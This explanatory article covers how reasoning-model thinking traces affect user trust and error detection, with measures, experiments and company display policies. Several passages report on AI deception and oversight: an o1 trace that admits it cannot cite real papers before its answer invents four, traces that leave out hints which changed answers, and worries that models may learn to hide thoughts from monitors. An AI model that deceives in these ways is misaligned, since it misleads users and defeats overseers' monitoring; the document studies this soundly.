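# Effects of showing reasoning-model thinking traces on user trust and error detection

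## What is a thinking trace, and how can its effect on a reader be measured?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long working text, called a thinking trace, before it gives its answer. Well-known examples are DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o-series. Many products show users the trace or a shortened version of it, on the idea that users can judge an answer better if they can see how it came about.

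Researchers can test that idea by giving some people an answer alone and others the same answer with a trace. They then compare how much each group trusts the answer, whether they accept it, and how often they accept it when it is wrong. Most such experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

### How a model comes to write a trace

An ordinary language model will write out intermediate steps if a user asks for them, typically with an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model does this without being asked because its developers trained it to. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained its first reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which is the source of much of what outsiders know about how traces originate.

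DeepSeek started from a base model, which can continue a text but has had no training as an assistant, and told it to put its reasoning between two markers and its answer after them. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the known solution, or ran the model's code against test cases, and gave a reward for a correct result and another for using the markers properly. Training then made the better responses in each group of 16 more likely and the worse ones less likely, according to the score

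A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the reward of the response. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Each right response then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

This reward does not depend on what the working text contains. The text still grew during training to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Over the same period, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in passages where the model reviewed its earlier work.

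The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the public version, DeepSeek added thousands of training examples in a conversational style and a reward for the share of words in the right language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text. DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the response after the trace, to avoid disturbing the reasoning. It trained the traces to be readable, but it describes no reward for helping a reader check the answer.

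Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) caution in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that where R1's traces resemble human thought, the resemblance may be due in good part to the selection of training data, some of which human annotators had corrected. A "hmm" in a trace, for example, may partly reflect a chosen writing style.

### Three texts for the same answer

Suppose someone asks this: a shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%, so what does the coat cost now? An invented trace, far shorter than most real ones, might run:

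> The price starts at 80. It goes down 25% and then up 25%, so the changes cancel and the coat costs 80 again. Wait, the second 25% applies to the lower price, not to 80. 25% of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. Then 25% of 60 is 15, and 60 plus 15 is 75. Hmm, let me check that another way. 0.75 times 1.25 is 0.9375, and 0.9375 times 80 is 75. Okay, the answer is 75.

The trace opens with a false start. The sentence after "Wait" is a self-correction, meaning any point where the model questions, rechecks or replaces something it wrote earlier. The check near the end is also a self-correction, although it changes nothing. "Wait" and "hmm" are hesitation words, which signal doubt or a recheck, whether or not a change follows.

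A summarized trace is a shorter rewriting, usually by another model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, for instance, had GPT-4o-mini summarize traces from DeepSeek-R1. For the coat it might read:

> Calculated the reduced price, applied the increase to that price, and confirmed the result with a second method.

The false start, which was the only sign that the problem contains a trap, is missing. The arithmetic is also missing, so a reader has nothing to check.

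A prompted step-by-step explanation is what an ordinary model writes on request:

> Step 1: 25% of 80 is 20, so the reduced price is 60. Step 2: 25% of 60 is 15. Step 3: 60 + 15 = 75.

This version includes the arithmetic but leaves out the detour. Many experiments use such explanations instead of full, unedited traces, which are much longer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), the explanations averaged just under four steps. By contrast, Marjanović and colleagues print a trace in which R1 works out how many ways eight people can sit round a table if three of them want to sit together. R1 restated the problem, as it usually does, and reached the correct answer, 720. It then tried other approaches, got 240 and later 480, and was still reconsidering in the twentieth round. People may not respond to a trace like this as they do to a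 four-step explanation. Marjanović and colleagues also found that the traces of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss follow a very different pattern from R1's.

A trace may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what actually led the model to its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, added hints to questions and found that 12 reasoning models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Like most experimenters, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, study how people respond to a trace, whether or not it is faithful.

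### Trust, reliance, discrimination and calibration

Trust is how reliable a person says the system feels to them, usually on a rating scale. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the system's answer. The two can differ, since someone may rate a system four out of five and still redo its calculation. Papers don't always use the labels this way. Lim and colleagues report a "reliance" score that measures trust, because it is people's rating, from 1 to 5, of how far they would rely on the reasoning.

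More acceptance is good news if the answers are right and bad news if they are wrong. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance. To see whether a display causes it, an experimenter has to know which answers are correct and keep two rates apart:

- the correct acceptance rate, H, is the share of correct AI answers that a reader judges correct;
- the false acceptance rate, F, is the share of wrong AI answers that a reader judges correct.

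Palod and colleagues use both (under the names "correct judgment" and "misjudgment") and add a measure they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are correct, then

false trust = (1 − p)F / [pH + (1 − p)F].

F is the share of wrong answers that the reader accepts, while false trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Palod and colleagues point out that low false trust does not prove skill, because a reader can achieve it by rejecting nearly everything.

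What one would like is a measure of how well a reader separates right from wrong answers, apart from any general tendency to accept. That is discrimination, and the standard tool for it is signal detection theory, which psychologists use for tasks such as picking out a faint tone in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who watch for faulty AI outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, took up the framing for people who accept or reject AI advice. The measure is

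d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The picture behind the formula is that each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing. Correct answers form one bell curve on that scale and wrong answers another, and the reader accepts whatever lies above some threshold. d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At zero, the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The formula assumes that both curves have the same width, which Berger and colleagues state openly and which a reader's judgments need not obey.

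The response bias c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] separately measures the reader's tendency to accept. It is negative when the reader leans towards accepting and positive when the reader leans towards rejecting.

### A display that raises trust and nothing else

In a hypothetical experiment, one group of readers judges 200 answers, 100 correct and 100 wrong, without seeing traces. A second group judges the same answers with traces.

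| | Answer only | Answer with trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Correct acceptance rate, H | 60% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate, F | 40% | 63% |
| False trust | 40% | 44% |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 60% | 58.5% |
| Response bias, c | 0 | −0.59 |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.51 | 0.51 |

With the trace, people trust the system more and recognize far more of its correct answers (first two rows). But they also accept more of its wrong answers, and they are no better than before at telling the two apart (third row).

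The measures do not always agree this closely. If F had risen only to 60%, both acceptance rates would have risen by 20 points and the share of right verdicts would have stayed at 60%, but d′ would still have risen to 0.59, because a 20-point increase changes z more the further it lies from 50%. A small gain in d′ with no gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a display helps. Researchers also cannot tell from d′ and c whether a trace makes readers less demanding or makes every answer look more convincing, because both effects produce the same values.

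In a small experiment, a reader may accept every correct answer, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones. Palod and colleagues used four correct and four wrong answers per reader. After the adjustment, a reader who judged all eight correctly would have H = 0.9 and F = 0.1, giving a d′ of 2.56, and one mistake would lower d′ to 1.81. Individual scores this coarse are of little use, so it makes more sense to pool the judgments of a whole group.

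### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. In the experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, participants solved ten logic problems of the kind found in the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI chat beside them, and after each problem marked on a slider how confident they were in their own response. So the confidence concerns the reader's answer and not the AI's. The basic measure is

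calibration bias = mean confidence − accuracy,

with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive values mean overconfidence.

Because the bias is an average, it doesn't show whether readers can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Suppose one reader gets 6 problems out of 10 right and reports 60% confidence on every problem. Another also gets 6 right, but reports 80% confidence on those and 30% on the rest. Both have a mean confidence of 60%, so both have a bias of zero, but only the second reader's confidence helps predict which answers are right. The confidence gap, which is mean confidence when right minus mean confidence when wrong, captures this difference. It is 0 for the first reader and 0.5 for the second. It applies the idea of discrimination to the reader's own answers.

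The Brier score takes in both aspects. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where cᵢ is the confidence on problem i (not to be confused with the response bias c) and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who reports 50% on every problem gets 0.25 however many they solve, which makes a handy yardstick. The reader who always reports 60% gets 0.24, and the one who can tell good answers from bad gets 0.06. A third, who also solves six problems but reports 90% throughout, has a calibration bias of 0.3 and a Brier score of 0.33, worse than if they had declined to commit themselves at all.

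### How the experiments are set up

In a between-subjects design, each person sees one kind of display and the experimenter compares groups, while in a within-subjects design everyone sees every kind. Palod and colleagues used a between-subjects design with 25 people in each of five groups. This prevents one display from affecting how a person judges another, but the groups may differ by chance. Twenty-five people judging four wrong answers each give at most 100 judgments per group for the false acceptance rate. If that rate is near 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for one group and 7 for the difference between two, even if every judgment were independent. A gap of a few points between groups is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

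The study by Fernandes and colleagues had 559 participants, so its estimates are far more precise, but its groups differed in more than the text on the screen. Users cannot see GPT-5's full traces, so the full-trace group worked with gpt-oss-20b while the others used GPT-5. Only the full-trace group had to press a button to see the final answer. The researchers picked problems on which the two models scored equally, which controls for the quality of the answers but not the quality of the writing.

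Lim and colleagues instead showed each of their 50 participants six formats of explanation, which removes differences between people from the comparison. But all six explanations concerned the same problem, so anyone who had worked it out from one format brought that knowledge to the next. Randomizing the order spreads this advantage evenly across the formats but doesn't remove it.

The choice also affects what counts as accepting an answer. If people answer once alone and again after seeing the AI's advice, the experimenter can see who switches. Berger and colleagues used separate groups, so they had to infer switching from the difference between them. For example, if 60% of people without advice disagree with the AI on a case, but only 45% of people with advice do, then a quarter of those who would have disagreed are inferred to have switched. Their d′ covers only cases where the person's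 own first answer differed from the AI's, so it is not directly comparable to a d′ computed over all answers. Palod and colleagues avoided the inference by asking people directly whether the AI's answer was correct.

Then there is the question of where the errors come from. Palod and colleagues used natural errors, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong. Those are the errors users meet in practice, but it may be hard to say at which step a long trace went off course. With error injection the experimenter places a known error in an otherwise sound text, and can then score localization, whether the reader points to the right step. Lim and colleagues made 42 such texts, each with one wrong calculation or one false premise, and checked them by hand. They concede that the results may depend on the type and place of the error. A planted slip may also stand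 out from the correct steps around it in a way that a model's own mistake, with everything after it built to fit, does not. (A trap for anyone comparing papers: a "false alarm" in Lim and colleagues is an error flagged in a correct text, while in Berger and colleagues it is wrong advice accepted.)

The choice of readers also matters. Palod and colleagues wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves, since anyone who could solve it wouldn't need the explanation. They recruited high school graduates and paid them 25 cents for each correct verdict to discourage guessing.

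Last, the experimenter decides how often the AI is wrong. Palod and colleagues made it wrong on 4 answers out of 8, and Fernandes and colleagues on 5 out of 10. The argument for so many errors is that with a nearly perfect AI, people who accept everything do well, and every display looks harmless. The drawback is that some of the results hold only for such an unreliable AI. In the invented experiment above, readers with a trace had a false trust of 44%. If the AI were right nine times in ten and both acceptance rates (H and F), and therefore d′, stayed the same, false trust would drop to 8%. But real readers might well grow less watchful once errors become rare, and an experiment with half the answers wrong cannot detect that change.

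## How much of the trace do AI products show, and why?

Researchers decide what text participants see in an experiment, but the company decides what users of ChatGPT or Claude see. Companies have changed what they show more than once. Full traces were briefly popular in early 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now offer summaries of their main models' traces.

### From o1 to Claude Mythos Preview

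When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, ChatGPT showed users a model-written summary of the trace instead of the trace itself. OpenAI conceded in its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), that hiding the trace had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer. Developers who used o1 through the API (the interface other software uses to send requests to a model) got neither the trace nor a summary, according to the essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025).

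DeepSeek did the opposite with R1 in January 2025 and showed every user the full trace. According to the same essay, this feature was hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to follow. That month, Google also let any developer see one model's thoughts by changing a setting. Google's guide, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*, warned that the thoughts could be quite verbose and advised developers to consider how much to show their users.

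On 6 February OpenAI began to show more detail for o3-mini, then its newest reasoning model. Free users got the new display as well as paying ones. It was still a summary. "These aren't the raw CoTs but it's a big step closer", wrote Noam Brown of OpenAI in a post that Mezha's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025) reproduces. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", a common name for the trace.)

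Anthropic went further on 24 February with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, letting paying subscribers and API users read the raw trace (*Claude's extended thinking*, 2025). It encrypted only potentially harmful passages, for instance about weapons or cyber attacks, and users saw a message that the rest of the thought process was not available. The company called the display a research preview and promised to weigh the pros and cons again for later models.

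Starting with Claude 4, Anthropic condensed long traces. It said only about 5% of traces needed a summary and most were short enough to display in full. By June 2025, Anthropic's developer guide, *Extended thinking*, described the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also sells access to Claude, and its own *Extended thinking* told customers to contact their account team for the full text. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview returned no thinking text unless the developer asked for a summary.

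### What people can see in late 2026

Anthropic has since made that the default for its newer models. Its current guide, *Thinking*, also states that no setting returns the raw trace. Gemini developers can switch on what Google now describes as summaries of the model's "raw thoughts". OpenAI also gives developers summaries for the models it runs itself, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full trace of gpt-oss, which other companies can run on their own machines.

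| Models | What a developer can get | How |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 and newer Claude models | Summary | On request; otherwise an empty field |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older | Summary | By default |
| Gemini | Summary | On request |
| OpenAI's hosted reasoning models | Summary | A setting for "concise", "detailed" or "auto" |
| gpt-oss | Full trace | By default, under the convention OpenAI recommends |

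Developers receive these texts. A developer who builds a tutoring app on Claude, for example, still has to decide whether students see the summary.

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026, a new version of GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking and add further findings later. Most experiments assume that the trace is complete before the answer appears. On 16 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Pro so that several agents (copies of the model that carry out tasks) can divide up a job. Users can follow the agents' progress and open a finished task to see what each one did.

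Anyone who runs an open model can see its full trace. Evidence about full traces therefore comes largely from open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 in the experiment by Palod and colleagues and gpt-oss in the one by Fernandes and colleagues. This evidence may not apply to the hidden traces of closed models, which could differ in length or style.

### How companies make and display a summary

Anthropic has a different model write the summary. The model that does the thinking never receives the summary, so the summary cannot influence the answer. The summarizer can also stream its text, so users don't have to wait for the whole trace. On Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, which Anthropic considers useful to developers refining their prompts. AWS warns that the summarizer's instructions may change, so two experiments run months apart with the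 same Claude model could show people rather different summaries.

OpenAI trained its summarizer for o1 to leave out content that the company's rules forbid. To check the result, it gave o1-preview the prompts from its standard test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In 0.06% of responses, the summary contained forbidden content but the answer did not, according to the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI also looked for training text copied into the summaries and found no improper cases.

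Neither test measures whether a summary matches its trace. TechCrunch, in *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025), reported that OpenAI's earlier summaries were sometimes wrong. Users can't catch such mistakes because the trace is hidden from them.

Real summaries vary in how much they keep. On the day o1 came out, the programmer Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, quoted a step from a crossword that Ethan Mollick had given the model. The summary reported that the first letters of 1 Across and 1 Down did not match and that o1 was considering CONS in place of LIES. So a self-correction survived, unlike in the invented summary of the coat problem. Anthropic's guide has an example in which the model looks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. There the summary gives every division:

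1071 = 2 × 462 + 147  
462 = 3 × 147 + 21  
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A reader can check each line and confirm that the answer is 21. But this calculation is short, and a summarizer condensing thousands of words must leave more out.

ChatGPT put o3-mini's steps in a panel that the user had to open, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI’s o3-mini now lets you see the AI’s thought process*. The panel's label gave the time the model had spent thinking. In examples in the o1 system card, the label reads "Thought for 5 seconds". Users who never open the panel still learn how long the model took, which may affect how careful the answer seems.

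Anthropic and Google let developers stream summaries while the model is still working. Claude's answer starts to appear sooner if the developer omits the summary. Anthropic is also testing short progress updates for long jobs in which Claude uses other software. In one example, the update is that a program never refreshes an expired login token and that Claude is now editing the file to fix this. An update like this tells the user what is happening but gives little of the reasoning behind it.

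### Reasons for showing the trace

When Anthropic published the traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it argued that they would make answers easier for users to understand and check. It added that its researchers had used contradictions between a model's trace and its answer to look for deception, and that many people found the traces fascinating. An OpenAI spokesperson promised that o3-mini's new display would give users "more clarity and confidence in its responses" (iClarified, *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini*, 2025).

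Users may feel more confident without checking answers any better, and Anthropic's announcement reports no test of whether they caught more mistakes. It does warn that models very often base decisions on factors they leave out of the trace.

TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier high-level overviews of the model's reasoning made it hard for developers to follow its logic and adjust their prompts. If a model misreads an instruction, the trace may contain the misreading, while the answer may show only that something went wrong.

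For the o1 system card, OpenAI had GPT-4o search about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers for signs of deception, and it flagged 0.17% of them. In one example, the prompt asks for papers on a physics problem. The trace contains a remark that the model cannot give real references and must not invent any, but the answer lists four. OpenAI looked for the first one and could not find it. A user could have seen the warning in the full trace, but would have seen it in a summary only if the summarizer had kept it.

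### Reasons for hiding it

OpenAI wants to be able to search traces for signs that a model is manipulating the user. In 2024, it argued that the model must be free to write anything for this to work, so OpenAI cannot train the trace to obey its content rules or to please readers. Without that training, a trace may contain things the company does not want users to see, so it keeps the trace for its own monitoring and gives users a summary.

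This is a good argument against training the trace to look presentable, but a weaker argument for hiding it, because a company can publish the trace without training it that way. Anthropic did much the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It showed the trace without giving it the usual character training, and warned users that the text might seem impersonal and that some of the thoughts might be wrong or misleading.

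Evidence that publishing traces distorts them would close the gap. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* attributes to OpenAI the fear that once the public can read the traces, developers have an incentive to clean them up in training, and the model may learn to stop writing down its bad ideas. Anthropic raised a related possibility, which it called much more speculative, that a model might hide certain thoughts if it learned during training that they would be shown. Neither company offered evidence that this had happened.

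OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons, without elaborating. Willison took this to mean that rivals could train their own models on the traces. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate the output of a stronger one. A trace is more useful for this than a bare answer because it contains the intermediate steps. After R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models. OpenAI's later developer guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries.

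Anthropic's current guide gives "preventing misuse" as the reason for summarizing the trace. In 2025, the company worried that people could study a visible trace to find ways around Claude's safeguards. It may also be concerned about copying, since several of its newest models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer, and the API labels such a refusal "reasoning_extraction".

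Raw traces can also be hard to read. In the trace about the physics papers, o1 wrote "There's no disclaim synergy with real references", and Armin Ronacher, a programmer, remarks in *What is reasoning* that the traces of OpenAI's models sound "really funny". OpenAI said in 2024 that it had also weighed user experience, and poor readability is a good reason to offer a summary. But it doesn't explain why users who want the original can't open it. That explanation has to come from the arguments about competition and safety.

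### What developers object to

On the day of o1's release, Willison complained that he had to pay for text he could not see. He builds software on language models and wanted to know how the model had handled a complex prompt, and he called the hidden trace "a big step backwards". Developers still pay for text they cannot see. Anthropic charges for every token of the full trace, even if it returns only a summary or an empty field, so a developer cannot check the bill against the text.

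Hidden traces also complicate longer conversations. Software that uses a language model normally sends the earlier messages back with each new request. Developers who don't receive a readable trace can't include it, so Anthropic supplies an encrypted copy to send back, and OpenAI offers encrypted content through a newer interface, the Responses API. The software engineer Goedecke accepts OpenAI's wish for secrecy but objects that the company advertises the Responses API as faster and easier when, in his view, its real purpose is to work around the hidden traces.

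Developers who request a reasoning summary do not always get one. In the OpenAI forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that they had asked for a detailed summary and received none. A reply on OpenAI's behalf said this was known and expected for certain requests, particularly those that let the model use tools, and that GPT-5 had an improved system. In 2026 another developer, JD42, reported in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27* that the "concise" setting had stopped producing any text. Gemini developers have had similar trouble, and Google advises them in *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide, to write software that can handle an empty summary. A product built on these services may therefore show reasoning for one answer and none for the next, for reasons unrelated to how reliable either answer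 is.

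## Do people trust an answer more after seeing a trace, and does its length matter?

In most experiments, people trust an answer somewhat more, or accept it more often, if they see some reasoning with it. Fernandes and colleagues, for instance, found that people who saw a summary trusted the system more than people who saw only the answer, but did not solve more problems. Palod and colleagues found that traces made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

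The length of a trace seems to matter less than whether people see one at all. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) compared a short passage of reasoning with a longer one and found almost no difference. But the longer passage in its printed example has fewer than 200 words, while a real trace can have thousands.

### A hiring task with a missing score

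Chen, Gao and Liang recruited 752 people online to play hiring managers. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education and another for experience. Participants saw ten past candidates and whether the company had hired each one, and had to work out from these cases whether it would hire a new candidate. They decided once on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, first or final.

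The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same ten cases. One group of participants saw only its recommendation, a second also saw brief reasoning for it, and a third also saw extensive reasoning.

For the second 20 candidates, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn in an interview. They knew that the AI never received this score. The researchers had generated the correct outcomes with a formula (a logistic model) in which one more point multiplies a candidate's odds of getting the job by 2.7 for education, 3.3 for experience and 4.5 for fit. They chose these weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people on the first 20 candidates and less accurate on the second 20. A sensible participant would therefore follow the AI often at first and less often later.

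| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from first to second phase (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Agreement here means that a participant's final decision matched the recommendation. In the first phase, extensive reasoning raised agreement by 2 percentage points (p = 0.005, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if reasoning had no effect). Agreement rose by 1.3 points with brief reasoning, but this could more easily be chance (p = 0.053). In the second phase, agreement rose by 4 points with brief reasoning and by 4.4 with extensive reasoning (p < 0.001 for both). The largest increase equals less than one of the 20 decisions each participant made in that phase.

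Chen, Gao and Liang conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning makes people use less of their own knowledge. Once participants had the score for personality fit, agreement with the AI fell by 11.5 points in the group that saw no reasoning and by 8.7 and 9 points in the two groups that saw it. The score also improved accuracy less in those two groups.

A simpler explanation for the smaller fall in agreement may be that there was more disagreement to reduce in the second phase. Without reasoning, participants disagreed with the AI on 11.3% of candidates in the first phase and 22.7% in the second. With extensive reasoning, they disagreed on 9.3% and 18.3%. Extensive reasoning therefore reduced disagreement by a little under a fifth in both phases, but the effect looks larger in percentage points in the second because disagreement was twice as common. Participants may have been no easier to persuade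 than before, but giving in now had worse consequences because they had important information that the AI lacked.

The accuracy figures measure improvement between phases, which can shrink because people do worse in the second phase or because they do better in the first. Chen, Gao and Liang report that seeing the reasoning made people modestly more accurate in the first phase, when the AI was the better judge. Part of the gap between 18.2 and 15 points therefore comes from higher accuracy in the first phase rather than from knowledge that people failed to use later.

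### Agreement as a measure of trust

Chen, Gao and Liang call agreement "trust", but it measures reliance. They gave participants a questionnaire about trust in AI only before the task, to check that the three groups started out alike, so we don't know whether participants felt more trust after reading the reasoning.

Reported trust and agreement with the model often go together. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), for example, agreement with the model's verdict was the strongest influence on reported trust. But agreement includes cases where participants had already reached the same decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, so a 90% agreement rate doesn't mean that people deferred to the AI 90% of the time. Differences between groups are still informative, because random assignment should make such cases about equally common in every group.

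The setting also limits how widely the result applies. About six in ten participants had some hiring experience, but real hiring decisions draw on more than two or three numbers. Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that real experts might resist the AI more, because they trust their own knowledge, or less, if the AI uses their field's jargon.

### One reason or three

In the printed example, the new candidate scores 1 for education and 3 for experience. The brief text, about 60 words long, says the company once rejected someone with the same experience and much better education, and recommends against hiring. The extensive text, about 180 words long, starts with the same argument, then adds that the company had hired someone with so little education only when their experience was exceptional, and that the candidate generally resembles people it had turned down.

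Chen, Gao and Liang suggest that people use a mental shortcut, judging a recommendation sound because the AI has visibly reasoned about the case, almost regardless of how much it reasoned. This would explain why brief and extensive reasoning had similar results, but there are several other possible explanations. The second and third arguments use the same ten cases as the first and reach the same conclusion, so they give an attentive reader little new evidence. The words also appeared on screen at 20 per second, far faster than people read, so some participants may have looked only at the opening lines and the decision.

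The experiment also does not rule out a modest effect of length. The p-values for the first phase imply a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points for a difference between two groups. Extensive reasoning had an observed advantage of 0.7 points over brief reasoning, so the true difference could plausibly range from slightly below zero to about 2 points. The upper end of that range is as large as the whole effect of extensive reasoning in that phase.

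A bigger problem for anyone interested in traces is how the researchers made the two texts. Gemini's own reasoning was too long for participants to read, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. They asked for an extensive version that gave three reasons for the final decision, in the first person, as if the writer were still working the problem out. They also asked for a brief version that gave the first sufficient line of reasoning and a clear decision, and ruled out endings such as "difficult to decide".

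Yet these instructions remove the self-checks, inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty that a model's reasoning naturally contains, and the case for showing people a trace rests partly on these. Chen, Gao and Liang acknowledge that they might help users notice a doubtful answer. In the printed example, one of the ten past cases counts against the AI's argument, because the company had hired someone with the same education as the candidate it rejected and less experience. The brief text omits this person, and the extensive text mentions them only to note that the new candidate doesn't fit that profile either. Participants were therefore reading something closer to an argument for the recommendation than to a record of how the model reached it. The experiment is good evidence that short, one-sided reasoning makes people agree more often, but it doesn't show whether a trace with its doubts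 left in would do the same.

### Thinking text that contains no reasoning

Some chatbots display thinking that expresses good intentions more than it works out an answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) tested how such text affects people who ask a chatbot for personal advice. The 234 participants each described a habit they wanted to change and a recent situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. Before the chatbot gave its advice, one group saw five seconds of emotionally supportive thinking, another saw five seconds of thinking that stressed expertise, and a third saw no thinking.

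One participant felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents. In the expertise version of the thinking text, the chatbot said it aimed to provide expert guidance, with insights from psychological studies. It then advised setting aside a regular time each week for calls or visits. GPT-4o wrote both the thinking text and the advice, but its instructions for the advice were the same in all three groups and did not include the thinking text. The thinking text therefore could not improve the advice, and it gave participants nothing they could use to check it.

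The displayed thinking still affected participants' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100 for "understanding and trust", the chatbot averaged 71.6 with expertise thinking, 65.4 with emotional thinking and 61.7 with none. Only the difference between expertise and no thinking was statistically significant (p = 0.033), so the experiment does not show that emotionally supportive thinking raises trust, though such thinking did make the chatbot seem warmer. Competence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were 5.6 with expertise thinking, 5.3 with emotional thinking and 5.2 with none, and these differences may well be chance.

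The trust result is weaker than it looks, because only one of the scale's four statements was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot had understood the person's goals, needs and intentions. The groups also differed in more than the text, since the group shown no thinking did not see the five-second animated display.

Many participants took the display as a sign of effort. One wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence", while someone in the group shown no thinking complained of minimal effort. But the display could also raise expectations that the advice, only a sentence or two long, didn't meet. One participant said the thinking had led them to expect a strategic, personal answer, which made the basic one they got more disappointing.

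### Length, effort and ease of reading

Researchers have offered several explanations of why visible reasoning might raise trust, and these differ in what they predict for longer texts.

One possible explanation is that people take length as a sign of strength. Chen, Gao and Liang draw on persuasion research from the 1980s by Chaiken and by Petty and Cacioppo. According to this work, people who lack the time or interest to weigh arguments often rely on simple cues, and a long message with many arguments seems more convincing than a short one.

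Another explanation is that people value work more if they can see the effort behind it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes the experiments by Buell and Norton (2011) that made this idea well known. People used simulated travel and dating websites, and those who watched a display of the site searching valued the service more than those who got identical results at once. When the researchers varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, the display helped at every length, but people tended to value the service less as the wait grew.

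People may also trust what they can easily follow. If so, a short, clear trace would raise trust by making the answer easier to understand, while a long, winding one could lower it.

| Explanation | Some reasoning instead of none | More reasoning instead of less |
|---|---|---|
| Length as a sign of strength | More trust | More trust |
| Visible effort | More trust | More trust if people judge effort by amount; no change if any visible work is enough |
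| Ease of reading | More trust if the text makes the answer easier to follow | Less trust if the text becomes harder to follow |
| Result of the hiring experiment | More agreement | No clear change |

The hiring experiment is evidence against the idea that readers take length as a sign of strength, at least for readers like its participants. They earned money for correct decisions and could compare each argument with the ten cases, so they had a reason to weigh what they read. The theory predicts that length has the strongest effect on people who don't weigh what they read, so someone who skims a chatbot's reasoning might still be impressed by its length.

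### Does waiting count as effort?

A longer trace usually means a longer wait, so an effect of visible effort could come from the wait rather than the text. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested the effect of waiting without a trace. They had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks, with each answer starting after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor while they waited.

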